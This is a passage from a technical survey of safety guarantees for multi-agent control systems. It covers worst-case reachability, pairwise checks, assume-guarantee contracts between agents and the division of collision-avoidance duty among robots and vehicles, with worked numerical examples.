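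Feng and colleagues use a statistical test instead of a proof. They look for a set of states in which the failure rate is at most 1%, with a chance of less than one in a billion that the test is mistaken. In a ten-dimensional problem with two cars in a narrow passage, they certified 3.8% of all states. Most of the rest were hopeless from the start, with cars facing away from their goals or heading for an obstacle at speed. The learned controller succeeded from only 5.3% of states. However, one controller steered both cars, so this test had no opponent either. A low failure rate over random states gives less assurance against a real attacker, who can steer towards the states that fail.

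Grid-based solvers also make errors. Feng and colleagues ran 20,000 random tests of a four-dimensional game between a car and an adversarial human. A grid-based solver rated the starting state as safe in 1,569 runs that ended in a collision, compared with 206 for the neural network.

### Why safe pairs do not make a safe group

Designers can avoid large state spaces by checking one pair of agents at a time. Computation then grows only with the number of neighbours, but the guarantee no longer covers the whole group. Chen and colleagues used this approach with up to five robot arms, and *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies it to arms with tasks such as keeping a cup upright.

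Suppose a satellite sits on a straight line between two others, and both approach it at 2 m/s with 50 metres to go. Avoiding either one alone takes only 40 metres, so both checks pass. But thrusting away from one means thrusting towards the other. The outer two close the 100 metres of free space at 4 m/s, so within 25 seconds at least one of them comes too close to the middle satellite, even if neither fires its engine.

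In such states, which the literature calls leaky corners, the agent passes every pairwise check but cannot satisfy all the constraints together. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three air taxis. Each pair starts in a state from which the two aircraft could avoid each other by cooperating, but when all three try to keep apart, they still come too close. Nobody assumed an attack, so pessimism did not cause the failure. Finding leaky corners without redoing the whole calculation for the larger group is an open problem.

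Choi and colleagues try to keep an agent's constraints from conflicting with one another. For each pair of agents they compute two value functions, a cooperative one for a neighbour that helps to avoid a collision and a worst-case one for a neighbour that attacks. They prove that an agent's constraints do not conflict if every neighbour is safe under the cooperative function and at most one is unsafe under the worst-case function. The agent can then coordinate with that one neighbour, while the others are far enough away to avoid the agent whatever it does. The proof still requires the neighbours to help avoid collisions, and it does not rule out two of them getting in each other's way.

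In practice, they turn the worst-case function into a distance. This distance is 4,600 feet for the air taxis, which must stay at least 2,200 feet apart. During training, an agent loses reward when more than one neighbour is within this distance and approaching. If several still get close, a safety filter deals with the most urgent pair first.

In a simulation with eight drones, twice as many as in training, this method kept the required separation throughout. A learned alternative and a standard barrier-function filter each broke it in about 9% of recorded moments. The results for air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air, were less clear. Where eight routes merged, the aircraft were too close in 0.021% of recorded moments, compared with 0.055% for agents trained without safety information, and trips took a third less time. Where two routes crossed, trips again took a third less time, but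 the aircraft were too close about as often, at 0.056% compared with 0.058%. Choi and colleagues state that their formal guarantee covers only pairs.

### The freezing robot

The main objection to worst-case analysis is that almost nothing is safe against an attacker. Suppose a robot has to cross a hall of 20 by 20 metres. A person walking at 1.5 m/s can reach any point within 4.5 metres in three seconds, so a dozen people, evenly spread, could between them reach every point in the hall. If the robot must find a three-second path that nobody could step onto before it moves, it will stay where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Hsu and colleagues note that it was common in the early years of robots that move among people.

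The game is less strict than this, because the agent can react as the others move instead of committing to a path. But tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem remains. With two arms, 6% of trials ended with neither success nor a collision, often because the arms got stuck when their goals were close together. The figure was 9% with three arms and 26% with five. Even when both arms in a two-arm trial reached their goals, their paths were about 27% longer than the central planner's.

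Sometimes even freezing does not help. The central filter allowed the two shuttles on a single track to be 7 metres apart at top speed, because both would brake. If one shuttle must assume that the other will never brake, no gap is large enough in the long run, because the other can still drive into the stopped shuttle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made the same point about the car surrounded on a highway.

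Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that the objection depends on how crowded the space is. A filter that acts only at the boundary of the unsafe set doesn't change an agent's actions while other agents are far away. Satellites are usually far apart, but agents in a warehouse aisle or on a busy road are near that boundary most of the time.

### Assuming less than the worst

One remedy is to watch the other agents and guard only against what they are likely to do. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes how control engineers have done this for machines that interact with people. The usual analysis treats the person as an adversary, which makes the machine too cautious even in ordinary encounters. Engineers can use a model of human behaviour, often learned from data, to narrow the range of what the person is expected to do next, and then plan for the worst case within that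 range.

The guarantee then holds only as long as the prediction is correct. Suppose the other satellite has never accelerated at more than 0.01 m/s², and the controlled satellite takes this as the limit. At an approach speed of 2 m/s, it now needs about 22 metres instead of 40. If the other satellite accelerates at 0.05 m/s², the controlled one may already be too close to escape. An attacker could deliberately behave gently until the others reduce their safety margins. Bajcsy and Fisac consider it an open problem how pessimistic such models should be.

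Bajcsy and Fisac want to apply the same game to chatbots, which would have to account for, for instance, a child who is told to microwave food in a bowl and may choose a metal one. The problem is harder here because it is much less clear how to bound what a person might do after reading a sentence than how to bound the thrust of an engine. They suggest using generative AI models to simulate people's responses.

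Designers can also prepare for several levels of pessimism in advance. Feng and colleagues trained a filter for a small racing car that takes the assumed size of the disturbances as an input, so its operator can adjust it without retraining. On a real track, the car completed ten laps without a collision with the filter, but had three collisions in the first lap without it. The disturbances were sideways drift and weakened controls, not other cars. The operator still has to choose the right level, and a level set too low gives no guarantee against a stronger disturbance.

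The other remedy is to accept a small risk. A probabilistic filter assigns probabilities to what the other agents may do, so it can ignore very unlikely attacks that would otherwise block every path. In return, it permits a failure rate δ. If δ is 0.001 per encounter and a fleet has 1,000 encounters a day, its owner should expect about one failure a day. Some methods instead limit the risk per time step, which can be a much weaker guarantee. With an independent 0.1% risk in each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure is only about 37%.

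Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures do little harm. They warn against relying on such guarantees for cars, because the most dangerous events are often so rare that they hardly affect the statistics. Unlike the wind around a drone, other agents may also change their behaviour in response to the filter, and the probabilities estimated from their past behaviour may then be wrong.

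## Contracts: when promises between agents add up to safety

If an agent's neighbours promise to do less than they physically could, the agent no longer has to leave room for the worst case. In the satellite example, the safe distance shrank by almost half under the assumption that the other satellite would thrust only gently, but that assumption was a guess from past behaviour. If the other operator builds such a limit into its satellite's software and lets outsiders check it, the first operator can base its plans on a promise instead of a guess.

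Contracts of this kind come from engineering, where the parts of a car or an aircraft are made by many suppliers and often fail to work together. Benveniste and colleagues cite market research from 2008 in which 63% of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late. With contracts, each supplier needs to know only what its part may rely on and what it must deliver. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets for this reason.

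Designers of groups of agents can likewise check each agent by itself, and no central component has to coordinate the agents while they act. Designers can also replace one agent without rechecking the whole group, as long as the new agent satisfies the old one's contract (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021, *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*).

### What a contract requires

Engineers write a contract as (A, G), for assumption and guarantee. In the framework of Benveniste and colleagues, both are properties of runs, so one can treat each as the set of runs that have the property. Let M be the set of runs that an agent's program allows. The agent satisfies the contract if

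M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, the guarantee holds in every run in which the assumption holds. In all other runs, the agent may do anything.

The aisle is safe if the two robots' speeds, v₁ and v₂, add up to at most 1. Robot 2 guarantees v₂ ≤ 0.4 whatever robot 1 does. Robot 1 guarantees v₁ ≤ 0.6 on the assumption that v₂ ≤ 0.4. If both satisfy their contracts, the aisle is safe. Robot 1's contract is satisfied by a program that always drives at 0.6, and also by one that drives at 0.6 until robot 2 exceeds 0.4 and then goes at full speed.

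A contract can also be useless. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if some program can satisfy it, and compatible if some environment can meet its assumption. A contract that assumes robot 2 is both moving and standing still is incompatible, and every program satisfies it because its assumption never holds.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For robot 1, the pair (v₂ ≤ 0.5, v₁ ≤ 0.5) refines (v₂ ≤ 0.4, v₁ ≤ 0.6), because it allows a faster neighbour and guarantees a lower speed. Any program that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original, so robot 1's owner can install such a program without asking anyone.

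Two contracts combine into one contract for the pair. The combined guarantee is that each agent meets its own contract. The combined assumption is the weakest condition under which both agents' assumptions hold, given that each agent meets its own contract. In symbols, it is the largest set A for which A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂, where each G also includes the runs in which that agent's own assumption fails. Suppose robot 1 also assumes that no person is in the aisle. The combined contract still has to assume this, but it no longer has to assume v₂ ≤ 0.4, because robot 2 guarantees it.

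These definitions are meant to let people work independently. If each program satisfies its own contract, the programs together satisfy the combined one, so the two programmers never need to see each other's code.

### Promises in a chain

Robot 1 relies on robot 2, which relies on no other robot. The same arrangement works for any number of agents if designers can order them so that each relies only on earlier ones. Every guarantee then holds if each agent satisfies its contract and the guarantees of the agents it relies on imply its assumption.

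To see why, suppose an agent breaks its guarantee. Its assumption must have failed, so an agent earlier in the order must have broken its guarantee too. Repeating this argument leads back to an agent that relies on nobody. That agent has no assumption that could fail, so it cannot have broken its guarantee. Saoud and colleagues prove the rule this way for agents that move in continuous time.

The chain rule covers progress as well as safety. If the first robot in a queue eventually leaves the loading dock, and each of the others eventually leaves if the one ahead does, then they all leave.

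### Promises in a circle

Agents that share a space usually rely on each other. When two cars meet on a narrow road, each relies on the other to keep to its side. Tracing a broken guarantee back from agent to agent then leads in a circle. A classic example from the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport shows that some circular promises are sound and others are worthless. In it, one agent controls a variable x, another controls a variable y, and both variables start at 0.

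In the first version, one agent promises that x stays 0 as long as y does, and the other promises that y stays 0 as long as x does. More precisely, if y has been 0 at every step up to step n, then x is 0 at every step up to n + 1, and vice versa. Both variables start at 0. If both have been 0 up to step n, the two promises together imply that both are also 0 at step n + 1, so by induction they stay 0 forever.

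In the second version, one agent promises that x eventually becomes 1 if y does, and the other again promises the reverse. If both variables stay 0 forever, neither agent has broken its promise, so the promises do not guarantee that either variable ever becomes 1. Similarly, two drivers at a junction may never move if each will go only if the other goes.

The induction works for the first pair because an agent that breaks a safety promise does so at some first step, and up to then the other agent has kept its side. A progress promise has no first step at which it is broken. Adding a deadline is not enough, because if each variable has to become 1 only one step after the other does, both can stay 0. One agent has to promise unconditionally to go first, so that the promises no longer depend on each other in a circle. Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010), in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning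 about Safety and Progress*, give a condition under which circular reasoning is sound for checking that one contract refines another. They test their method on a protocol for tree-like networks that needs both safety and progress.

The first version needs the extra step. Suppose each agent promised only that its variable is 0 up to step n if the other variable is 0 up to the same step. Both could then switch to 1 at the same step without breaking their promises, because each agent's assumption would fail just as its guarantee did. The condition M ∩ A ⊆ G has the same weakness, since it applies only to whole runs. If one agent's contract has "y is always 0" as A and "x is always 0" as G, and the other agent's contract swaps x and y, a run in which both variables switch at once breaks neither contract.

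Only one of the two agents needs to promise the extra step. If x stays 0 up to step n + 1, then y does too, even if y's agent promises only to match x step by step.

### When there is no next step

Real vehicles move in continuous time, which has no next step, so an induction can't proceed step by step. Saoud and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to satisfy a contract. An agent satisfies it weakly if, whenever the assumption has held up to a time t, the guarantee has also held up to t. The agent satisfies it strongly if the guarantee then continues to hold until t + δ, for some δ > 0. Weak satisfaction is enough for a chain of contracts but generally not for a circle.

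Saoud and colleagues show this with a system that receives its own output, and the same mathematics works for two robots at the edge of a zone that both should stay out of. Let x and y be the distances they have moved into the zone, both 0 at the start. Each robot moves at a speed equal to the square root of the other's distance:

dx/dt = √y and dy/dt = √x

If one robot stays out, the other does not move, so each weakly satisfies the contract "if the other stays out, so do I". But the equations also allow x = y = t²/4. Each robot then has speed t/2, which is the square root of t²/4. Both robots are outside the zone at time 0 and inside it at every later time, so neither is ever the first to break its guarantee.

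Strong satisfaction rules this out. Suppose each robot reacts to where the other was a tenth of a second ago. If one robot has stayed out until time t, the other stays out until at least t + 0.1, so the induction can advance a tenth of a second at a time. Saoud and colleagues prove that only one agent in each circle needs to satisfy its contract strongly if the others satisfy theirs weakly. They also require that if a guarantee holds at every moment before some time, it holds at that time too.

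This last condition fails for strict limits. Suppose two robots copy each other's position exactly, and each promises to stay less than 1 metre from a line as long as the other does. If they start on the line at t = 0 and move away together at 1 metre per second, then at every moment before t = 1 both are within the limit and will stay within it for some further time δ. But δ is less than 0.1 at t = 0.9 and less than 0.01 at t = 0.99. Because the steps keep shrinking in this way, the induction never reaches t = 1, when the robots break the limit.

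*Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas, 2023) uses strict limits and therefore requires uniform strong satisfaction, meaning that a single δ must work at all times. Its theorem for circles also requires that every agent starts within its guarantee and that its neighbours' guarantees fit inside its assumption. The paper applies the theorem to tasks with deadlines. In one example, a robot must come within 5 units of a target at some time between 5 and 10, and another must stay within 3 units of it until time 10. The paper converts each task, including a promise to arrive, into a safety promise to respect a limit that applies at every moment and tightens over time.

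Most designers will not have to worry about robots like the two that drift. Saoud and colleagues prove that for contracts of the form "stay in this set", weak satisfaction is enough, even when the contracts depend on each other in a circle, if the equations of motion are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in position changes the speed by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A speed equal to the square root of distance violates this condition near zero. A distance of a millionth of a metre gives a speed of a thousandth of a metre per second, and the ratio of speed to distance grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

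When the condition fails, a safety margin can help. Robot 1 could plan for v₂ ≤ 0.45 even though robot 2 promises v₂ ≤ 0.4. If speeds change continuously and the robots start within their guarantees, this margin turns weak satisfaction into strong satisfaction. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) extends the distinction between chains and circles to systems that mix smooth motion with sudden jumps.

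### Rights to a stretch of road

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, base their contracts on rights to space. At every moment, the traffic rules give each vehicle a free stretch of road along its planned route. Each vehicle guarantees to drive safely within its stretch, assuming that the others respect the rules too, which makes the promises circular. Each vehicle works out its own stretch from the traffic rules and what it can see, whereas a central coordinator assigned the stretches in Bozga and Sifakis's earlier work.

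A vehicle can keep this guarantee only if it can stop in time. Let D(v) be the distance it needs to stop from speed v. If its free stretch has length s, it must keep D(v) ≤ s. If a lower speed limit V begins at distance s, it must keep D(v) ≤ s + D(V), so that it can slow down to V before it gets there. In each control step, the autopilot chooses the largest change of speed that leaves these conditions true at the end of the step. They are then true at the start of the next step, so the argument continues by induction, as it did for x and y.

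In one example, a car may drive at up to 100 km/h for the next 40 metres and up to 50 km/h for the 100 metres after that, and then it must stop. It can brake at 3.4 m/s². From 50 km/h it needs about 28 metres to stop, so to slow to 50 km/h in time, its present stopping distance can be at most 40 + 28, or 68 metres. At 90 km/h it would need about 92 metres, so it is already too fast. At 60 km/h it needs only 41 metres, but it still cannot use its full acceleration of 2.5 m/s² for one second, because it would cover 18 metres and its stopping distance would rise to 54 metres, for a total of 72 metres, which is over the 68-metre limit.

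Bozga and Sifakis reduce driving to three situations: following a road, merging and crossing. Overtaking, for instance, consists of two merges. Their autopilot treats the limit of its view ahead as an obstacle, and it assumes that on every side road a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit from just out of sight. Bozga and Sifakis prove that an autopilot that is safe in each situation is safe over a whole journey, provided that the transitions between situations meet certain conditions.

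These contracts require fewer assumptions about other cars than RSS does. The free stretch ends where the car in front is now, so the safe gap doesn't depend on how hard that car can brake. But the contracts require longer gaps, about 126 metres instead of 70 in the motorway example.

### Negotiating until the promises fit

Traffic law already divides up the road, but in other settings designers have to find promises that fit together. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) describes how a computer can find them by negotiation before deployment. Each subsystem begins with a region in which it must stay. The computer calculates how much the subsystem's neighbours can vary without pushing it out of that region, and this limit becomes the subsystem's assumption. It then calculates the smallest region in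 which the subsystem is sure to stay, and this becomes the subsystem's guarantee. If the guarantee is too wide for the neighbours' assumptions, the computer shrinks the region in which the subsystem must stay and repeats the calculation.

One of their examples is a ring of heated rooms, each exchanging heat with the two next to it. Every room starts between 24 and 26 degrees and must stay between 20 and 30. The table gives the limits in degrees.

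| Round | Neighbours' temperatures a room can tolerate | Temperatures it promises to keep | Do the contracts fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9 to 27.1 | 20.0 to 30.0 | No |
| 2 | 23.3 to 26.7 | 23.8 to 26.2 | Yes |

In the first round, a room could drift to 20 degrees and still keep its promise, but its neighbours can tolerate nothing below 22.9. The second round therefore starts by requiring each room to stay between 22.9 and 27.1 degrees. The rooms can then promise a narrower range than their neighbours need.

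In the other example, a leading vehicle has three followers in a single lane, and demands pass from the back to the front. The last vehicle can tolerate a difference of up to 0.86, in the model's units, between the speed of the vehicle ahead of it and the leader's speed. The original safe region of the vehicle ahead allowed a difference of up to 1.56, so that vehicle has to accept a smaller region and make a demand of its own. The first follower can tolerate a difference of only 0.14, but the vehicle ahead of it is the leader, for which the difference is always zero, so the contracts are compatible. In a longer platoon, the demands might become too strict for some vehicle to meet.

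When the subsystems form a chain or are all identical, the procedure finds contracts that fit if any of the kind it searches for exist. In other cases, any contracts it finds are still sound, but it may miss some. Tan and colleagues stress that a failed search does not mean the system is unsafe. Designers can then treat several subsystems as one and try again, but repeating this eventually leads to one calculation for the whole group.

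### Do the promises add up to the requirement?

Contracts that fit together prove that every agent keeps its guarantee. But the group is safe only if these guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole group, and they may not. The sepsis experiment had a contract for each module but none for the whole program, so every agent could have kept its guarantee while the program still missed too many cases.

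Defenders of contracts may reply that designers can find this gap before deployment by checking whether the combined contract refines a contract for the whole group. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) does this with a standard optimisation method. Dividing a requirement into contracts is harder. Benveniste and colleagues automatically derive the suppliers' contracts for a simple parking garage, and even this example was "much too complex to be dealt with by hand".

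Dividing a requirement also rules out some safe behavior, such as the two robots driving at 0.7 and 0.2 when their limits are 0.6 and 0.4. Someone also has to think of the requirement first. A limit on each agent's request rate would have prevented the flood of job requests, but to set one, a designer would have had to foresee that individually harmless requests could together cause a problem.

### Can each agent keep its promise?

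*Verifying Compositional Refinement* calls a contract consistent if it permits at least one response to every behaviour of the surroundings that it allows. This condition is not enough for an agent that has to act before it knows what the others will do. Suppose agent 1 in the aisle promises always to choose differently from agent 2. A permitted response exists for each of agent 2's choices, but the agents choose at the same time, so agent 1 cannot know which response is right.

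Designers can avoid such promises by requiring a strategy that uses only information the agent has when it acts. In the traffic construction, the stopping-distance condition provides such a strategy, because a vehicle that meets it can always brake in time. Tan and colleagues find a barrier function for each subsystem to show that its controller can keep the promise. Their subsystems receive their neighbours' current states, so each can adjust its response to them. Without this information, a subsystem would need one response that works for everything its neighbours may do, and might have to make a weaker promise.

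If an agent has learned its behaviour, it may be impossible to prove that its program keeps a promise. Designers can instead enforce the promise with a shield, as Adalat and colleagues do. In every case, the proof depends on a model of the agent itself. If the road is icy and D(v) is too small, the car will break its guarantee even though its software is correct.

### What if the assumption is false?

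Contracts are weakest when their assumptions are wrong, because an agent then no longer has to keep its promises. Bozga and Sifakis assume that other vehicles obey the traffic rules and that a separate module gives each autopilot an accurate picture of its surroundings. A car that enters a junction on green keeps its contract even if another driver runs the red light and hits it. Their proof, like the one for RSS, does not cover human drivers who break the rules.

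Designers can respond by assuming less about how an agent's neighbours will behave. Each additional behaviour they allow for takes away some of the agent's freedom, and allowing for everything that is physically possible is worst-case analysis. They can also make different assumptions about different neighbours. A warehouse robot could rely on promises from its owner's other robots, whose programs the owner can check, and still guard against anything a visiting robot might do.

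Designers can also watch for the moment an assumption fails. Benveniste and colleagues note that software can automatically generate monitors from formal contracts. Saoud and colleagues define satisfaction moment by moment instead of over whole runs, so a monitor can identify when a contract fails, and everything the agent guaranteed up to then still holds. With strong satisfaction, the guarantee lasts for δ longer. In the example with delayed reactions, δ is a tenth of a second, which is rarely enough to stop a vehicle, so a contract that must still hold after an assumption fails also has to reserve room for a fallback.

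Some assumptions fail because another agent's owner gains from breaking a promise. The logic of contracts gives that owner no reason to keep the promise, so agents with different owners may also need payments or penalties.

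## Dividing the duty to avoid harm

A contract fixes each agent's limits before deployment. If robot 1 may drive at up to 0.6 in the aisle and robot 2 at up to 0.4, robot 1 has to stay within 0.6 even while robot 2 stands at a charger. Agents that cooperate while they act can avoid this waste by redividing a joint safety constraint at every moment or by taking turns. Each agent still relies on the others to do their part, but the group can adjust the division to what each agent needs or can manage at the time.

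### One constraint, two robots

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a line and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let the barrier function h be the distance between them minus 1 metre. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive number γ. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink, so the robots can approach the minimum distance but never get closer than that.

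Since h shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the robots' speeds, the condition becomes v₁ + v₂ ≤ γh. The speed robot 1 may choose therefore depends on the speed robot 2 chooses at the same moment. Responsibility shares remove this dependence by giving each robot its own limit. Robot 1 keeps v₁ ≤ αγh and robot 2 keeps v₂ ≤ (1 − α)γh, for some α between 0 and 1. The shares α and 1 − α sum to one, so adding the two limits gives back the joint condition.

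With the robots 5 metres apart, h is 4. If γ is 0.5 per second, their speeds may add up to 2 m/s, and an equal split allows each of them 1 m/s. If robot 1 carries an urgent order and plans to drive at 1.5 m/s, while robot 2 plans to drive at 0.5 m/s, the equal split slows robot 1 down even though the pair would be safe at those speeds. With α = 0.75, both robots can drive at their planned speeds.

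Real robots cannot change speed instantly, so their filters limit acceleration instead. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, use a barrier condition of this kind. For two robots on a line, and with the settings from their simulations, a simplified version is

b₁ + b₂ ≥ 4c − 4h

where b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which the robots brake and c is the speed at which they approach each other. If h is 1 metre and c is 1.5 m/s, they must together brake at 2 m/s². An equal split requires 1 m/s² from each. If robot 1 is a heavy loader that can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it cannot meet its share. A split of 25% and 75% works, provided that robot 2 can brake at 1.5 m/s². Even a share of zero leaves a robot with a duty, because it still may not speed up towards the other.

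Roboticists split the duty to avoid collisions equally between robots before barrier functions became common. A robot's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other robot kept its present velocity. If two robots each swerve as though the other will not, both overreact, then swing back into each other's way once the danger has passed. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, each robot makes half of the necessary change. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists ORCA, a successor to this method, among the geometric techniques for avoiding collisions without a central controller. Kim and colleagues note that such methods need little computing power but guarantee safety only for a limited time ahead.

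### Shares that a robot cannot meet

In a barrier-function filter, each robot changes its intended action as little as possible while meeting all its shares of the duty to avoid harm. Kim and colleagues prove that every pair of robots stays safe as long as every robot can find an action that meets all its shares, but a robot with several neighbours may not find one.

Suppose robot B stands on a line between A and C, and both drive towards it. Each pair is in the situation above and needs a combined 2 m/s² of braking. Under an equal split, B must accelerate at 1 m/s² away from A and at 1 m/s² away from C, which is impossible because these are opposite directions. But if A and C each take the whole duty and brake at 2 m/s², B can stay where it is. The satellite between two others had no safe option because its neighbours would not help, whereas here the neighbours would help and the only problem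 is how the duty is split.

### Four ways to set the shares

Kim and colleagues give a larger share of the duty to robots that can accelerate more strongly back towards their intended course, because these robots lose less by swerving. If one robot's share exceeds what it can physically do, a step called clipping shifts the excess to the other robot, provided that robot can take it on. Each pair of robots calculates its shares without a central computer, but each robot needs to know its neighbour's limits and intended motion.

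They tested this with five types of robot, including one that can only drive forwards. With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot had no action that met all its constraints in 3.48% of control steps. Setting shares by capability reduced this to 2.29%, and clipping reduced it further to 1.92%. The robots that can only drive forwards benefited most, and their figure fell from 13.47% to 6.62%. A calculation for one pair at a time cannot rule out B's problem, so a robot in B's position brakes as hard as it can.

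The same trials support cooperation over worst-case analysis. When the 30 robots cooperated, 89.6% reached their goals in time, compared with 1.0% when each robot treated its neighbours as worst-case obstacles. The cooperating robots came too close to one another more often, 5.1 times per trial against 1.4, but the robots using worst-case analysis hardly moved and so had few chances to collide. The cooperating robots' violations of the safe distance were also small, averaging about 2 centimetres.

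*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) proposes an auction that assigns the whole duty for a pair of agents to one of them. When two agents are on course to pass too close, each calculates how much it would have to change its intended acceleration to prevent this by itself. Its bid is the square of that change, and the agent with the lower bid takes the duty. An agent that cannot fulfil the duty within its limits bids infinity, and a cap limits how many duties one agent can have. Neighbours exchange bids directly, so no central computation is needed. The agents kept their distance in simulations with 3, 8 and 20 agents, but Autenrieb and Spiller do not compare the auction with any other way of dividing the duty.

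In this scheme, an agent without the duty has more freedom than it would with a share of zero, because its filter drops the constraint altogether. Suppose B wins the duty towards A, and C wins the duty towards B. B then accelerates away from A at 2 m/s² and towards C, which has not allowed for that. As a safeguard, an agent must always respect the constraint for neighbours that are critically close, whoever won the auction.

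*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the auction with a central program. The program chooses which agent in each pair takes the duty, deciding all pairs together to minimise the total cost, and then broadcasts the result. In a simulation with 100 agents, all reached their goals after 7.50 seconds, compared with 22.60 seconds when every agent reacted to every neighbour. But the simulated agents had no limits on their acceleration, and the safety proof assumes that every agent can meet its duties, so the paper does not address B's problem. The proof also assumes that no neighbour accelerates towards the responsible agent harder than that agent expects.

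This program may not need to be central. As written, no condition links one pair of agents to another, so the best assignment gives each duty to whichever agent in the pair has the lower cost. Two neighbours could work that out themselves. A central program would be more useful if it also limited each agent's total load.

### An exact test for conflicts

Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, address B's problem directly. They begin with a test of whether any joint action satisfies all the constraints. It gives each constraint a weight, with the weights summing to one, and compares the weighted braking that the constraints demand with the most that the agents can supply:

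M = min over all weights of (weighted supply − weighted demand)

A suitable joint action exists exactly when M is at least zero.

For the three robots, a weight of one half on each pair gives a weighted demand of 2 m/s². B contributes nothing to the supply, because moving away from A brings it closer to C. If A can brake at 1 m/s² and C at 2.5 m/s², the supply is 1.75 m/s², so M is negative and no joint action works, even if B has a stronger motor. If C can brake at 3 m/s² and B can accelerate at 1 m/s² or more, M is zero.

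The weights also show where a conflict lies. Relaxing the one constraint that the test identified made 94% of 52 simulated conflicts solvable. Relaxing the constraint for the closest pair, an obvious first guess, rarely helped. The test covers only the present moment, so a group that passes it may still be heading for a conflict.

Sah and Keshavan then choose the shares that make the smallest margin among the agents as large as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Any non-negative shares that sum to one preserve the barrier condition, so the shares can change at every step without weakening the guarantee. A central computer needs the state of the whole group to solve the linear program, but it broadcasts only the shares, and each agent picks its own action.

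They compared the methods in crowded simulations with 6 to 12 vehicles that could accelerate only in the direction they were facing. In fleets with engines of different strength, some vehicle or the central filter had no permitted action in the following percentages of control steps:

| Method | Steps without a permitted action | Central computation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 51.0% | None |
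| Shares by capability | 49.2% | None |
| Shares from the linear program | 6.2% | Sets the shares |
| Central filter | 5.6% | Sets all actions |

The optimised shares therefore came close to the central filter. Vehicles violated the safety distance in 24 of 160 runs, compared with 118 under equal shares. That is a large improvement, but the vehicles still got too close in 15% of runs, and the test used no hardware. Setting shares by capability made little difference here, but it reduced failures by a third in the trials by Kim and colleagues. Those trials were much easier, since even equal shares failed in only 3.48% of steps.

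Part of the remaining gap persists however the duty is shared. Suppose that A can brake at up to 1 m/s² and C at up to 3 m/s². A central filter can make B accelerate at 1 m/s² away from A and towards C, and make C brake at 3 m/s² to compensate. No division into shares can produce this result. A can take on at most half of the duty it shares with B, so B must accelerate towards C to meet the rest, but B is forbidden to do so even if its share of the duty with C is zero.

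Dividing the duty to avoid harm also assumes that each party has accepted its share, which human drivers have not done. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of cars weaving through highway traffic to narrow a worst-case analysis to what drivers do to avoid a collision. The self-driving car can then count on some help from a human driver without an agreement, as long as that driver behaves like those in the recordings.

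### Taking turns on the road

Cars can share the duty to avoid a collision by adjusting their speed or braking to different degrees, but a lane change is all or nothing. For such choices, deciding the order in which cars act matters more than dividing the duty into shares. The protocol by Cai and colleagues sets this order locally, on a road map made up of grid cells, and gives every car a turn in each time step.

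*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) introduced behavioural profiles, which are sets of rules in ranked tiers. A car first uses its profile to choose an intended action. It counts how many rules each action would satisfy in each tier and compares the counts from the top tier down. Suppose one action is safe, avoids deadlock and saves fuel, for a score of [1, 1, 1], and another is safe, comfortable and courteous, for a score of [1, 0, 2]. They tie in the top tier, and the car chooses the first action because it scores higher in the middle tier, even though the other satisfies more rules in the bottom tier. If the ranking were only partial, the car might be unable to compare two actions, and other cars could not then predict its choice.

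Cai and colleagues rank ten rules, with safety and traffic law at the top. They postpone the check for collisions with moving cars, because a car that applied it at this stage would never propose to change lanes.

The cars then determine who goes first. Among cars travelling in the same direction on the same road, those ahead have precedence over those behind, and cars that are level with each other have equal precedence. Because this order follows position along the road, it cannot form a cycle, and the judgements each car makes locally always agree.

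A car that wants to change lanes sends a conflict request to any nearby car beside or behind it whose intended action conflicts with its own. Two actions conflict if the cars would overlap or if the rear car could no longer stop in time. If the other car could not make enough room even by braking fully, the first car sends no request and does not change lanes in that step.

When cars conflict, the one with the most tokens wins, and identification numbers break ties. A car's token count is the number of steps for which it has failed to make progress. Suppose car A has three tokens and wants to move into the left lane, where car B, just behind, has one. B loses and must brake. If the collision check also passes, A changes lanes and its count returns to zero.

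Every car can always fall back on braking fully in its own lane, and no car may take an action that would make this fallback unsafe for itself or for any other car.

### What the protocol guarantees

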